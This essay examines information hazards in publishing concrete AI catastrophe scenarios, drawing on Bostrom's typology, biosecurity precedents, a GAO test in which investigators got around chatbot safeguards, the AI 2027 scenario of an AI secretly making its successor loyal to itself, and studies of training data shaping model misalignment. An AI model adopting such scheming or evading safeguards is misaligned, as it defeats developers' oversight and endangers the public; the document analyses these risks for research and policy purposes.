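# Information hazards and the publication of concrete AI catastrophe scenarios

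## What an information hazard is and how the idea became a norm

People who warn that artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe often write concrete scenarios, with actors and a sequence of steps, in which a small group uses an AI system to kill a great many people or AI systems seize control from the humans who run them. Readers can check a scenario for weak steps, which they cannot do with the bare claim that catastrophe is possible, but a few might also learn from it how to cause one. An author therefore has to decide what to publish and what to leave out. The usual vocabulary for that decision comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who introduced the term "information hazard", or "infohazard", for the risk that true information causes harm when it spreads.

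In a misuse scenario people do the harm using AI as a tool, while in a takeover scenario the AI systems do it themselves. A misuse scenario could instruct a reader who wants to copy it, but a takeover scenario has no obvious human imitator, and the worry is about the companies that build AI and the models that train on published text. *How I think about catastrophic biological risk Part II* makes the same distinction within biological risk. It puts AIs as potential bad actors in a separate category from human misuse, and says this category might come to outweigh the others.

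### Bostrom's typology

Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Most of the paper is a catalogue of some thirty types, from weapon blueprints to film spoilers. Five of its "modes" of transfer matter to someone writing a scenario:

- **Data hazard:** specific data create the risk, such as a blueprint or the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen.
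- **Idea hazard:** a general idea is enough, because a capable reader can work out the rest. Bostrom's example is the idea of using fission to make a bomb.
- **Attention hazard:** the idea is already public, and the harm comes from pointing at it.
- **Template hazard:** the text offers a model that people may imitate, perhaps without noticing.
- **Evocation hazard:** the manner of telling stirs up states of mind that a dry account of the same events would leave alone.

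Attention hazard is the least obvious of these, and Bostrom's argument for it bears most directly on published warnings. He argues that because there are countless ways to do harm, an adversary has to search for the most effective ones, and defenders who discuss their worst vulnerabilities shorten that search. The better defenders are at identifying real threats, the more their conclusions help the adversary. The fact that information was already on the internet therefore doesn't fully justify repeating it. The argument gives the direction of the effect but not its size, which must depend on how much attention the subject has already had. A digest of the main writings on infohazards, published by the charity incubator Nonlinear, includes the contrary view that one more public discussion of a thoroughly discussed danger adds little, with AI risk as the example.

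A harmless, made-up example shows how the modes accumulate. Suppose an author wants to warn a small town that somebody could use an AI system to wreck its annual pumpkin show. The shortest version of the warning is one sentence: "With today's AI, a single spiteful grower could ruin the show." This creates an attention hazard at most. Everybody already knew about the show and knew that AI systems write fluent text, but a spiteful person with a hundred possible targets now has a reason to look at this one.

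The second version adds a method. The grower has an AI system imitate the show secretary's style and sends every competitor a notice saying the weigh-in has moved to the following Saturday. This version is an idea hazard because anyone competent can work out the remaining details.

The third version is a short story. It prints the false notice word for word, the growers' addresses, and the afternoon when the secretary is on a train and cannot answer the telephone, all of which are data hazards. Its hero, a witty grower who has been wronged and whom the reader comes to like, adds a template hazard. The long closing scene of empty trestle tables adds an evocation hazard. Neither of these depends on the details of the method. The author could remove the addresses and keep the hero, or keep the whole method and tell it drily.

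Bostrom's definition of an information hazard covers only true information, which makes it hard to apply to a speculative story. He sets aside the harms of false information because many of them are obvious, and Convergence Analysis' *What are information hazards?*, a 2020 explainer, emphasizes the same restriction. A plot set in the future is not yet true or false, but parts of it can be true. It may be a fact about the town, for example, that nobody ever checks where the secretary's notices come from, even though the grower is invented. To tell whether a draft is an information hazard in Bostrom's sense, its author must therefore know which steps would work, and often has no idea. One of Bostrom's own examples also fits the restriction poorly, because it involves a fictional character. To illustrate the harm that bad role models do, he cites the "Werther effect", or copycat suicide, which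 takes its name from a wave of deaths that followed a 1774 novel by Goethe.

### What Bostrom leaves open

Bostrom's catalogue gives little guidance on what to publish. He does not estimate how common or serious the harms are, or weigh them against the benefits of information. "In many cases, the best response is no response," he writes, because the benefits may be so large that people share too little even after accounting for every hazard. His milder alternatives to secrecy include putting less effort into finding certain things out, choosing a different format, and sharing more when the danger lies in partial information. In a comment under the explainer, the Convergence Analysis writer adds that the term refers to a risk of some harm, whatever the net effect. Calling a text an infohazard therefore does not show that publishing it would do more harm than good.

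Bostrom is also sceptical of the people who conceal information. He quotes the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz, who argued that access to secrets confers status and is many insiders' chief source of power, so it is unsurprising that they see publication as a danger. *Thoughts on The Weapon of Openness* summarises Kantrowitz's larger claim as being that secrecy does more harm than good in the long run, even when the aim is to out-develop an adversary. This claim needs more support. In its notes on this line of argument, Nonlinear points out that it comes without examples and asks why private companies, which also hide their product development, do not decay in the same way.

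Clumsy attempts to suppress an idea can make matters worse, because an adversary who notices them may infer that the idea is valuable. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. In 2010 a user called Roko posted a thought experiment on LessWrong, an online forum on reasoning and AI risk. It described a future AI that punishes people who foresaw it and did not help to create it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the forum's founder, deleted the post and banned the subject for years, and the ban did much to make "Roko's basilisk" famous.

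The basilisk episode became the standard cautionary tale, but one famous failure doesn't show much about how often suppression fails. Nonlinear's digest covers an essay on such backfires by Will Bradshaw, who observed that "we can see the numerator, but not the denominator", because successful suppression goes unnoticed. The basilisk was also an unusual kind of hazard, since the supposed danger fell on whoever understood the idea. Some people reserve the word "infohazard" for that kind. In the title of a 2022 post listed on LessWrong's *Information hazards* page, Yudkowsky tells readers not to use the word for "collectively destructive info", but most writers on catastrophe use it in that wider sense.

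### From typology to habit

The people who adopted Bostrom's terms were mostly in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find out how to do the most good, and in the community around LessWrong. They wanted rules they could act on, and they took most of them from biosecurity, where a published detail might help someone make a weapon.

In *Info hazard guidance for biosecurity discussions*, Bakerlee and Alexanian tell newcomers to check with others, ideally senior people, before publishing even a blog post. The 2024 version is used in an introductory course. "Be an agent, not a unilateralist," they write, because twenty-four people may have had a dangerous idea and kept quiet, but the twenty-fifth can still release it for good. They describe the guidance as a work in progress and say it is not official policy.

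They also answer authors who think an idea will come out anyway. In their example, a weapon design accounts for 5% of the catastrophic biological risk over the next thirty years and will become common knowledge in ten years if nobody mentions it. Publishing it today increases the exposure by half, from twenty years to thirty, which adds about 2.5% to the whole thirty-year risk. They call the example contrived, and it leaves out any defence that people might build in the extra ten years. But it shows that publishing an idea now can make a difference even if somebody else would eventually think of it.

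In 2023, the user more better asked the Effective Altruism Forum for advice in *How to navigate potential infohazards*. One commenter recommended talking an idea through with an experienced person, but conceded that this does not scale well.

Another habit is to ask which reader the author fears. *Bioinfohazards*, a 2019 essay by Crawford, Adamson and Ladish, separates bad actors, who want to do harm, from careless ones, who do it through enthusiasm or ignorance. It also separates ideas from the details of carrying them out, which gives four cases. A bad actor may lack only the idea, or may have had it for years and lack the details. Careless actors are easy to forget. In 1997 a rabbit disease began to spread in New Zealand after the authorities had refused to approve it for pest control, and officials believe that farmers smuggled it in. The farmers meant no harm to people but judged the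 matter differently from the regulator.

The third habit is to lean towards silence when in doubt, though in principle the advice is more graded. Under the procedure in Nonlinear's digest, an author first considers how large an effect the information could have, then how soon other people would discover it, and controls the information itself only when the effect is large and the discovery rare. Even then, the author can reframe the text, publish part of it, or show it to a few people. By 2022 the AI company Conjecture had turned such considerations into a written internal policy, partly out of concern about information that would speed up the arrival of human-level AI.

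In practice, people were often cautious without first following any such procedure. Crawford and colleagues complained that someone could end a discussion by crying "Info hazard!" without giving reasons, since the reasons might themselves be hazardous. They saw this happen even when the information was already available. Nonlinear's digest also reports a survey of effective altruists in which some respondents thought that certain groups were far more risk-averse than experts in the field found necessary.

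Forum moderators could be much more permissive. In *Thoughts on the Scope of LessWrong's Infohazard Policies*, Pace (2020), an administrator of the site, explained why he would not delete a post that criticised the main US public health agency early in the coronavirus pandemic. He counted even an argument with a false conclusion as an infohazard, which Bostrom's definition excludes. But he knew of only two kinds of information that people in biosecurity agreed on suppressing: designs for pathogens that could kill millions, and weaknesses that adversaries could currently exploit. He would move a post containing such a design back to the author's drafts and then talk to the author. Steven Byrnes drew a similar line in a comment on *My Mental Model of Infohazards* (MadHatter, 2023). He strongly favoured telling the public what uranium enrichment is and why it matters, but strongly opposed enabling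 millions of people to do it in their garages. Most concrete AI catastrophe scenarios fall somewhere between those two, so the distinction leaves many cases unresolved.

### The unilateralist's curse

Much of the case for asking others before publishing comes from *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016). Suppose several people hold the same draft scenario and any one of them can publish it. They all want what is best for everyone and differ only in their estimates of what publication would do. If publication would do harm, it still happens as soon as one person wrongly judges it beneficial, so the most optimistic member decides for the whole group. Similarly, the winning bidder in an auction tends to be the one who most overestimated the prize's value.

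Let *p* be the probability that any one person mistakes a harmful publication for a safe one, and let *N* be the number of people. Each holds back with probability 1 − *p*. If their errors are independent, all of them hold back with probability (1 − *p*)^*N*, and the harmful text appears with probability

*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

If *p* = 0.1, then with five people *P* = 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41%. With twenty people it is about 88%, even though the people in the larger group are no more reckless.

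The result depends heavily on the assumption that people's errors are independent. People who read the same essays and trust the same advisers tend to make the same mistakes, and if all five made exactly the same errors, the probability would fall back to 10%. Drafts of AI scenarios usually circulate in small groups, whose errors are probably somewhere between independent and identical. The model also assumes that everyone has the same aim. If they disagree about what is good, the person who publishes may not have made an error.

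Bostrom and colleagues offer three kinds of remedy for the unilateralist's curse. First, people can share what they know, although with an information hazard, sharing may itself be the disclosure in dispute. Second, each person can correct for the curse privately by asking what publishing the draft would be worth if everyone else would withhold it. In one version of the model, where true values and errors both follow a standard normal distribution, a lone decider should act on any estimate above zero, while each of four deciders should act only on an estimate above 1. Third, people can keep their own opinions but let the group decide, by voting or, if they cannot communicate, by imagining how a vote would go.

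The unilateralist's curse can also block useful warnings. Suppose five people review a useful scenario, each has an independent 10% chance of misjudging it as dangerous, and a single objection is enough to stop it. The chance that it is blocked is the same 41%, rising to 88% with twenty reviewers. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the same problem in reverse and cite vetoes in the United Nations Security Council as an example. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, infers that people who can each block a project should raise their estimate of its benefit. A majority vote protects against both failures. On the same assumptions, five voters reach the wrong answer less than 1% of the time. The argument therefore supports consulting other people, but not letting the most worried of them decide, which deference to the cautious can easily become.

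Bostrom and colleagues also raise a historical objection themselves. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how hopeless the American position in Vietnam was, and most colleagues with the same access would presumably have voted against the leak. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a critical post on LessWrong, concludes that a general principle of conformity would further slow progress, and that people who want silence should argue from specific harms. Bostrom and colleagues reply that other pressures towards conformity used to be stronger, so the curse may have done some good by offsetting them.

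Armstrong's answer is more useful to an author because it identifies where the curse matters most. Institutions such as drug trials and courts already catch many individual errors, so the curse matters most where they do not. Armstrong names rare extreme disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, with future AI as a case of all three. However, the harm a written AI scenario can do depends on what a reader is able to do with it.

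## Whether misuse scenarios help people who want to cause harm

For a misuse scenario to lead to an attack, a hostile person has to read it, find the idea new, and decide to try it. That person then has to fill in the missing details and succeed in the attempt.

A published misuse scenario may not help someone who wants to cause harm. Suppose a growers' society newsletter warns that a spiteful grower could send competitors a forged notice with the wrong date for the pumpkin show. Such a grower may not read the newsletter, or may already have thought of the forgery. If the idea is new, the grower may still never act on it. Doing so would require a sample of the secretary's letters and a list of addresses, which the newsletter did not print. Even a perfect forgery would fail if one competitor called the secretary to check the date.

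It is hard to judge how much a published scenario helps attackers. The people best able to carry out an attack are the least likely to need a stranger's idea for it, and someone who does need the idea may be unable to do the rest. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) therefore assesses information by who might misuse it. If the likely attackers are few and sophisticated, defenders can share easily discovered information widely, because those attackers probably have it already. If they are many and unsophisticated, most of them may never reach even an obvious insight alone, so sharing it could help them.

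### Added risk against prompted defences

Let *N* be the number of hostile readers to whom the idea is new, *m* the chance that the scenario moves any one of them to try it, and *s* the chance that an attempt succeeds, including the work of filling in missing details. When these chances are small, the scenario adds a risk of about *N* × *m* × *s*. Let *D* be the fall in risk from defences that the scenario prompts. Publishing makes an attack less likely overall if

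*N* × *m* × *s* < *D*.

In an invented example, a scenario reaches 100 hostile readers who had not thought of the idea. Each has one chance in 10,000 of trying it, and one attempt in a hundred succeeds, so the added risk is 100 × 0.0001 × 0.01 = 0.0001. The scenario also leads somebody to install a safeguard that cuts the existing risk of such an attack from 1% to 0.98%, a fall of 0.0002. Publication then removes twice as much risk as it adds. But if each reader's chance of trying the idea is ten times higher, the added risk is 0.001, five times what the safeguard removes. With the other figures unchanged, publication increases the overall risk once that chance exceeds one in 5,000.

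Nobody has measured *m*. Hostile readers who do nothing with a scenario leave no record, and no ethical experiment could give such readers a promising plot and count how many attempt it. An author who is sure that publication is safe, or sure that it is reckless, is guessing whether one such reader in 10,000 would act or one in 1,000. The formula also leaves out readers who already knew the idea but had their attention drawn to it, so *N* should probably be larger than the number of readers who were new to the idea.

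*D* is easy to exaggerate. A safeguard counts only if it would not have been adopted anyway, and the author has to discount its value by the chance that nobody acts on the warning. If the chance that someone does act is one in ten, the expected benefit in the example falls to 0.00002, and publication does more harm than good even with the smaller *m*.

Scenarios can still help defenders see dangers they would otherwise miss. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that analysts cannot assign probabilities to harms nobody has imagined, and that they tend to infer future risks only from past experience. It proposes generating and refining catastrophe scenarios systematically. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, 2026) points out that the US government already requires insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and calls for the same exercise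 for the most severe AI risks. However, insurers can use scenarios that are never made public, so both proposals support writing scenarios more than they support publishing them.

### The biosecurity precedents

Most of the real cases come from biology, but even there, controlling knowledge is a fairly recent concern. According to *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* (2014), Western policy before September 2001 focused on physical control of pathogens and on who had access to them.

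The most frequently cited evidence for withholding misuse scenarios is an al-Qaeda memo. In 1999 Ayman al-Zawahiri, later the group's leader, wrote to a colleague that they had noticed biological weapons only after their enemies repeatedly expressed concern about how easily such weapons could be made. American reporters obtained the memo from a computer in Kabul two years later. Lewis and colleagues go slightly further, writing that US concern over bioterrorism prompted the group's programme. The memo is one man's account of where an idea came from, but it is rare direct testimony that public warnings can influence a hostile reader. The warnings drew al-Qaeda's interest, but the group invested in the programme for years and never demonstrated a serious operational capability.

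Those warnings were also quite general. Al-Zawahiri picked up the claim that the weapons were easy to make, and an author can repeat such a claim without including any technical content. Removing the methods lowers *s* but may leave *m* almost unchanged.

In an older example from Lewis and colleagues, Western powers publicly renounced biological weapons in the Geneva protocols, and Japan inferred that they thought the weapons useful. Japan went on to develop and use its own in the Second World War. The outcome was worse than in the al-Qaeda example, and Japan had the resources of a state, which al-Qaeda lacked.

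In 2005 Lawrence Wein and Yifan Liu submitted a paper to *PNAS*, the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences, that mathematically modeled a deliberate poisoning of the American milk supply. A senior health official called the paper a road map for terrorists and asked the Academy to withhold it. The Academy delayed publication for about a month while it consulted the government, then printed the paper in full. An accompanying editorial argued that the relevant information was already public and that the analysis would help defenders. No such attack is publicly known to have followed.

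That outcome is weaker evidence than it looks, because even in the pessimistic version of the invented example, where publication adds a risk of 0.001, no extra attack would follow 999 times in 1,000. A better reason to doubt that the milk paper was a road map is that a reader would still have needed an opportunity to attack and access to a dangerous agent. *Contextual Factors Among Indiscriminate or Large Attacks on Food or Water Supplies* (Brainard and Hunter, 2016) reviewed incidents from 1946 to mid-2015 and found that opportunity, particularly access to dangerous agents, was key to most of the attacks that people carried out.

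In 2011 two laboratories, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States and Japan, reported that they had made a bird flu virus more transmissible between mammals. Critics feared that publishing the results would make it much easier to create a damaging strain. Defenders replied that health authorities needed to know which changes to watch for in wild viruses. A US advisory board first recommended against publishing the papers in full, the Dutch government tried to restrict publication through export controls, and flu researchers paused such experiments. The board changed its mind after seeing revised manuscripts, and both papers appeared in 2012 with their methods included. The lasting result was a set of policies for vetting proposed experiments before funding them. Lewis and colleagues observe that the argument over publication remains largely unresolved.

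They also warn that trying to impose secrecy late can draw attention to a finding, as the ban on *Spycatcher* did to the book. Fouchier had already presented the work at a conference in Malta by the time the board intervened, so secrecy was no longer an option.

The most recent of these precedents involves AI directly. In 2022 Fabio Urbina and colleagues reported in *Nature Machine Intelligence* that a model built for drug discovery had generated thousands of toxic molecules within hours when they set it to seek harmful compounds instead of beneficial ones. They feared that others could do the same with similar tools. They published the general finding as a warning to their field but withheld the molecules and the details that would have made the work easy to repeat. This kept the data hazard out of print, but the paper could not give its warning without spreading the idea hazard. It quickly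 became a standard example in discussions of AI and chemical weapons. Nobody made the molecules for the study, and turning a list of them into a weapon would still take much more work.

Withholding information can also do harm. In 2013, researchers who believed they had found a toxin that resisted existing antitoxins kept its genetic sequence out of public databases. The journal agreed because no treatment existed, but the restriction also meant that fewer groups could look for one. When other laboratories eventually received samples, their results contradicted the original claims about both the toxin's sequence and its resistance to antitoxins. Withholding the sequence had delayed the discovery that the toxin was less dangerous than it seemed.

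These precedents support withholding methods and being careful with claims that harm is easy to cause. They give much less support to staying silent about whole categories of danger.

### Open strategy, closed technique

One argument for openness is that a warning can help defenders more than attackers, even though it informs both. Defenders have to divide money and attention among many possible catastrophes, so they need the whole list, whereas an attacker needs the know-how for only one. On this view, authors should publish what could happen, which tends to help defenders, and withhold the technical details of how to do it, which tend to help attackers. Secrecy about what could happen also distorts priorities. If people discuss asteroids freely and biological dangers only in private, funders will overrate asteroids. And an idea that an outsider had in an afternoon is probably already familiar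 to any specialist who wanted to misuse it.

This is a sensible default, with two qualifications. By the distinction Lewis and colleagues draw, the specialist is the wrong benchmark if the likely attacker is an amateur. They also compare a dangerous project to a puzzle, in which the piece that is hardest to discover is the most hazardous to publish. That piece is usually technical, but it could be the general insight that something is possible at all, in which case publishing the strategic discussion reveals most of what matters. An author who suspects this can first tell the few people able to build a defence, as computer security researchers tell a vendor about a flaw before they tell the public.

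Another objection to withholding scenarios is that attackers rarely want new ideas. Terrorist groups have quickly taken up new means of communication, from newspapers to livestreaming, but for attacks they have mostly used whatever was cheap, reliable and easy to get. In the 2000s, governments warned about weapons of mass destruction and digital sabotage while attackers were turning to knives and vehicles. In May 2026, sceptical terrorism researchers could still argue that many of the most feared uses of AI, such as inventing new weapons, were hypothetical. If they are right, an elaborate plot has a low *m* and a low *s*.

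The same argument also lowers *D*, which counts against publishing exotic scenarios. A government that spends money on a vivid but unlikely catastrophe has less for likelier attacks, and fear can prompt responses that are themselves harmful. The prospect of terrorists with weapons of mass destruction was a major part of the case for invading Iraq in 2003. An opinion piece in Breaking Defense (2026) urges AI companies to treat conventional threats as about as important as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones. A scenario about a strange weapon could draw their attention away from conventional threats.

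Recent reports undermine the claim that terrorists hardly use AI, though. In 2025, Computer Weekly's *Terrorist potential of generative AI ‘purely theoretical’* reported that Jonathan Hall, the British government's independent reviewer of terrorism legislation, still considered the threat "purely theoretical" without further evidence of use in practice. Since then, *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026) has described interviews in which former members of the Nigerian group Boko Haram said they had begun using AI years earlier. ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) cites authorities who say gunmen in Florida and Canada used AI to plan shootings, and also mentions a failed attempt to get a model's help in building weapons.

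These reports concern people who already intended violence and wanted help with fairly ordinary forms of it. That fits a 2026 analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* forecasts that the effect of AI will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary". Seeking such help also differs from learning an idea in a published scenario.

### How capable AI changes the sum

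Capable AI systems may move the terms of the inequality in opposite directions. A chatbot can suggest methods of attack, sometimes without being asked for a particular one, so fewer hostile readers would need a published scenario to get the idea, which lowers *N*. But it may also supply details that the author deliberately left out, which makes a bare idea more useful and raises *s*. Nobody has tested either mechanism with real scenarios and real attackers.

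The invented figures show why the net effect is hard to guess. Suppose AI halves *N* to 50, because half of those readers have already got the idea from a chatbot, and raises *s* fivefold to 0.05. Publication then adds a risk of 50 × 0.0001 × 0.05 = 0.00025, which is more than the 0.0002 the safeguard removes, so it would be harmful if AI changed nothing else. But attackers who never read the scenario also have the chatbot. If their chance of success rises fivefold too, the existing risk goes from 1% to 5%, and a safeguard that still removes a fiftieth of it reduces risk by 0.001. Publication then lowers the overall risk, provided that the safeguard works as well against attackers with AI as against those without it.

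The closest thing to a test of the argument about missing details is *Artificial Intelligence*, a November 2026 report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal matters for Congress. In spring 2026, GAO staff gave each of four leading chatbots one of two broad kinds of conventional attack to plan. All four produced a method and other specifics within 12 hours, and GAO checked the plans' feasibility through research, surveillance and interviews with experts. The information wasn't new, but the chatbots combined it into workable plans in hours rather than weeks or months. The investigators triggered safeguards in every case, such as refusals or account suspensions, but got around them with common techniques.

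GAO supplied a bare idea and the chatbots supplied much of the rest, as would be expected if the argument is right. But GAO tried each chatbot only once and had no comparison group working without AI. Nobody carried out the plans, so the test provides little evidence about the final, practical steps, where al-Qaeda's biological programme failed. It also covered conventional attacks, while the most alarming scenarios involve weapons that require laboratory skill. Weak safeguards are also found beyond those four products. CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* (2026) reports on a test by Tech Against Terrorism in which three in five models failed.

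If these results hold more widely, leaving out all the technical details protects less than it used to, because amateurs may no longer get stuck without them. The decision to publish then depends more on whether the idea itself is new and attractive. GAO nevertheless redacted its specific results to prevent misuse, according to ABC News. That still makes sense, since a tested plan is more useful to an attacker than knowing that a chatbot might write one.

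### The Belfer Center pre-mortem

*A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, which Stephen Casper, Juelich and others published at Harvard's Belfer Center in October 2026, is a current example of a misuse scenario. In a pre-mortem, people imagine that a failure has already happened and ask what caused it. The paper makes nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major attack with AI may occur and outlines two hypothetical scenarios. It focuses on mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments that could make the attack possible.

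In an interview with Pazzanese (2026), *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, Casper defined a "major" event as a terrorist incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than a billion dollars of damage, thresholds borrowed from existing AI laws. Casper expects such attacks to be biological, chemical or cyber. The attacker, he predicts, will probably use either an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, or a poorly safeguarded closed one, which stays on its developer's computers.

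A hostile reader would learn little from any of this. AI companies and government institutes already name the same kinds of attack in their risk assessments, and an attacker needs no special insight to prefer a model with weak safeguards. For these parts of the paper, *N* is probably close to zero, and any added risk comes from renewed attention. The level of detail matters most in the two scenarios. The Belfer Center's public summary describes them only as illustrative and does not discuss the hazard of publishing them.

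The possible benefit is unusually clear because the paper is aimed at developers, who could strengthen their safeguards, and governments, which could require them to do so. Casper also hopes that if an attack happens, the paper will speed up a better-informed discussion and help prevent a second or third. This possibility adds to *D* even if everyone ignores the warning at first.

The predictions let readers check the authors' judgement, but some will be easier to check than others. After an attack, almost any closed model that helped the attacker will look poorly safeguarded, so a prediction of poor safeguards can be proved wrong only if someone defines good safeguards beforehand.

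## Whether takeover scenarios influence AI developers and AI models

A takeover scenario could do harm by making companies and governments rush to build powerful AI, or by becoming part of AI models' training data.

### *AI 2027* and the race to build AI

The best-known takeover scenario is *AI 2027*, which former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and three co-authors published in April 2025. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that uses its own AI systems to speed up AI research. China steals one of the models, and its leading company stays a few months behind. During 2027 OpenBrain builds Agent-4, which secretly tries to make its successor loyal to Agent-4 rather than to the company. The story then splits into two endings. In the "race" ending, the committee overseeing the project lets the work continue because China is close behind, and in 2030 the AIs kill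 everyone. In the "slowdown" ending, the committee stops to investigate, and the American AI ends up under human control.

The race ending implies that the winner of an AI race gets nothing, which gives readers who believe it a reason not to race. However, both endings present superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond the best humans in every field, as near and decisive. A reader who accepts this but doubts that the AI would turn on its makers has a reason to build it before rivals do.

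*AI 2027* partly addresses the worry that publishing a scenario could help cause the events it describes. It states that the scenario is not a recommendation, and a footnote adds that some people mix predictions with recommendations in the hope of creating a self-fulfilling prophecy. "We emphatically are not doing this," the footnote says. But a prediction can be self-fulfilling even if its authors don't intend it to be.

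In *SE Gyges response to AI 2027*, a critique on LessWrong, the blogger SE Gyges argues that readers broadly take AI 2027 as a recommendation, and as a warning about competition with China more than about unsafe AI. The rivalry drives the plot, and only American AI turns out safe, so safety and American victory start to look like the same goal. Gyges' main example is JD Vance, the US vice president, who said in an interview that he had read the scenario. When asked whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too.

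Another commenter saw Vance's answer as a success, arguing that American officials had treated new technologies as a contest with China for over a decade, so a vice president who did not dismiss a pause had already shifted somewhat. Gyges replied that policymakers reject a pause whenever somebody presents it as an alternative to beating China. The commenter is probably right that *AI 2027* did not cause Vance's worry about China, which was already common in Washington. But nobody knows what he would have said without reading it, so the interview is poor evidence for either side.

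The AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind *AI 2027*, has since made its own wishes clearer. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July that the group wants to delay superintelligence until 2040, partly through a verified slowdown agreed between the United States and China. This recommendation came fifteen months after the scenario, when many readers had presumably already drawn their own conclusions.

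### Whether warnings drew people into the field

A remark by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, is evidence that warnings about AI can backfire. By February 2023, Eliezer Yudkowsky had spent much of the previous two decades warning that artificial general intelligence (AGI), or human-level AI, could kill everyone. That month, Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI. Altman said Yudkowsky had gotten many people interested in AGI, helped the AI company DeepMind find funding, and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI.

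Altman's remark is weak evidence about scenarios. He was writing in public about a prominent critic of his industry and may have been teasing him, whereas the al-Qaeda memo was private. He was also crediting years of essays, arguments and personal contacts rather than a single story. The founders of OpenAI and DeepMind might have built much the same companies without Yudkowsky, and some of the people he drew in might have been more careful because of him. The remark makes it plausible that warnings lead some people to build AI, but it doesn't show how many, or whether the world is worse for it.

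*Examples of self fulfilling prophecies in AI alignment*, an online thread that collects suspected cases, links to Altman's remark. It also suggests that *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 series of essays by Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI researcher, is a possible cause of racing. Those essays openly urged the United States to stay ahead, so even if they did encourage a race, that is little evidence that a story in which racing kills everyone would do the same.

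In 2024 the AI safety researcher Tamsin Leake raised a related worry about technical ideas, in a LessWrong post urging people to stop publishing ideas, insights and research about AI. Leake argued that far more people, with far more money, were working on making AI powerful than on making it safe, so a published insight would mostly help the larger group. A takeover scenario differs from a technical insight because it can only affect what a company wants to do, while a better training method is useful to any company that reads about it, whatever the company thinks of the danger.

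*AI 2027* describes both the prize for winning the AI race and, in explanatory boxes, techniques that might speed up AI progress. One technique lets a model reason in long strings of numbers instead of words. It comes from a paper that Meta published in 2024, and *AI 2027* guesses that leading companies had not adopted it because it made training too inefficient. Those companies hardly needed a scenario to learn about it, so including it is at most what Bostrom calls an attention hazard. An author can fairly easily leave a new technical idea out of a scenario, but the prize is much harder to leave out, because without it the characters have no reason to race.

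### How a story could shape a model

Takeover scenarios may influence AI models through their training data. In pretraining, a model learns to predict a vast body of text, and predicting what characters do requires some grasp of how different kinds of character behave. Post-training then shapes the model into an assistant, usually one that calls itself an AI. Much of what the model has learned about AIs comes from human writing about them. If the AIs in those texts mostly lie and resist being switched off, the model may come to treat such behaviour as normal for an AI.

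Alex Turner, a Google DeepMind researcher, focused on this worry in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models*, an essay posted in March 2025 under the name TurnTrout (2025). A model is misaligned when it pursues aims its developers did not intend. Turner argued that training a model to predict blog posts about powerful AIs with bad goals might make it more likely to adopt bad goals, and proposed experiments to test this. In Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*, Turner still called the problem "pretty hypothetical" but said the mechanism was probably real.

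Transformer also describes a demonstration that written descriptions can change a model's behaviour. Researchers trained a model on text stating, among other things, that a chatbot named Pangolin answers in German and that a company named Latent makes Pangolin. When they told the model in a prompt that it was Latent's AI, it answered in German.

Anthropic reported something similar in a commercial model. During training, Claude 4 sometimes took on the persona of a deceptive AI from the company's own research, probably because it had trained on the published transcripts. Anthropic had to take extra measures to remove the behaviour. This is the closest known case of a particular publication about a misaligned AI affecting a model's behaviour. However, those transcripts concerned an AI made by Anthropic, which a later Anthropic model could easily mistake for itself, whereas *AI 2027* uses invented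 companies and models.

### A controlled test

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran the first controlled test of the hypothesis in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on 500 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of web text. They then trained the models on another 50 billion tokens of longer and better material, in a stage called midtraining.

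One model received this text unfiltered. For another, the researchers used a list of blocked terms to remove most discussion of AI, along with hostile descriptions of other intelligent non-humans. Two more received the unfiltered text plus AI-written documents, about 1% of the total, that showed AIs behaving either badly or well in dangerous situations. The added documents included mock research papers, mock news reports and science fiction.

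The test consisted of 4,174 short scenarios, each offering one aligned and one misaligned action. In a question based on *AI 2027*, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the model's own. The added text included documents matching the questions drawn from articles, but not those drawn from textbooks. The percentages are how often each model chose the misaligned action before post-training.

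| Training text | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Most AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AIs added | 9% | 6% |

Random guessing would give 50%, so the unfiltered model's choices between the two actions were not far from chance. The extra documents about bad AIs moved them closer to chance but made no difference on the textbook questions. The documents about good AIs had a much larger effect, which carried over to questions they did not cover.

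All four models then went through the same post-training, which shrank the differences between them but did not remove the benefit of the good documents. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model given those documents chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the unfiltered model. In the main experiment, the model trained on extra text about misaligned AIs was also less misaligned than the unfiltered model after post-training. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for later training to target. However, some of the harm persisted when they added documents about misaligned AIs only late in training.

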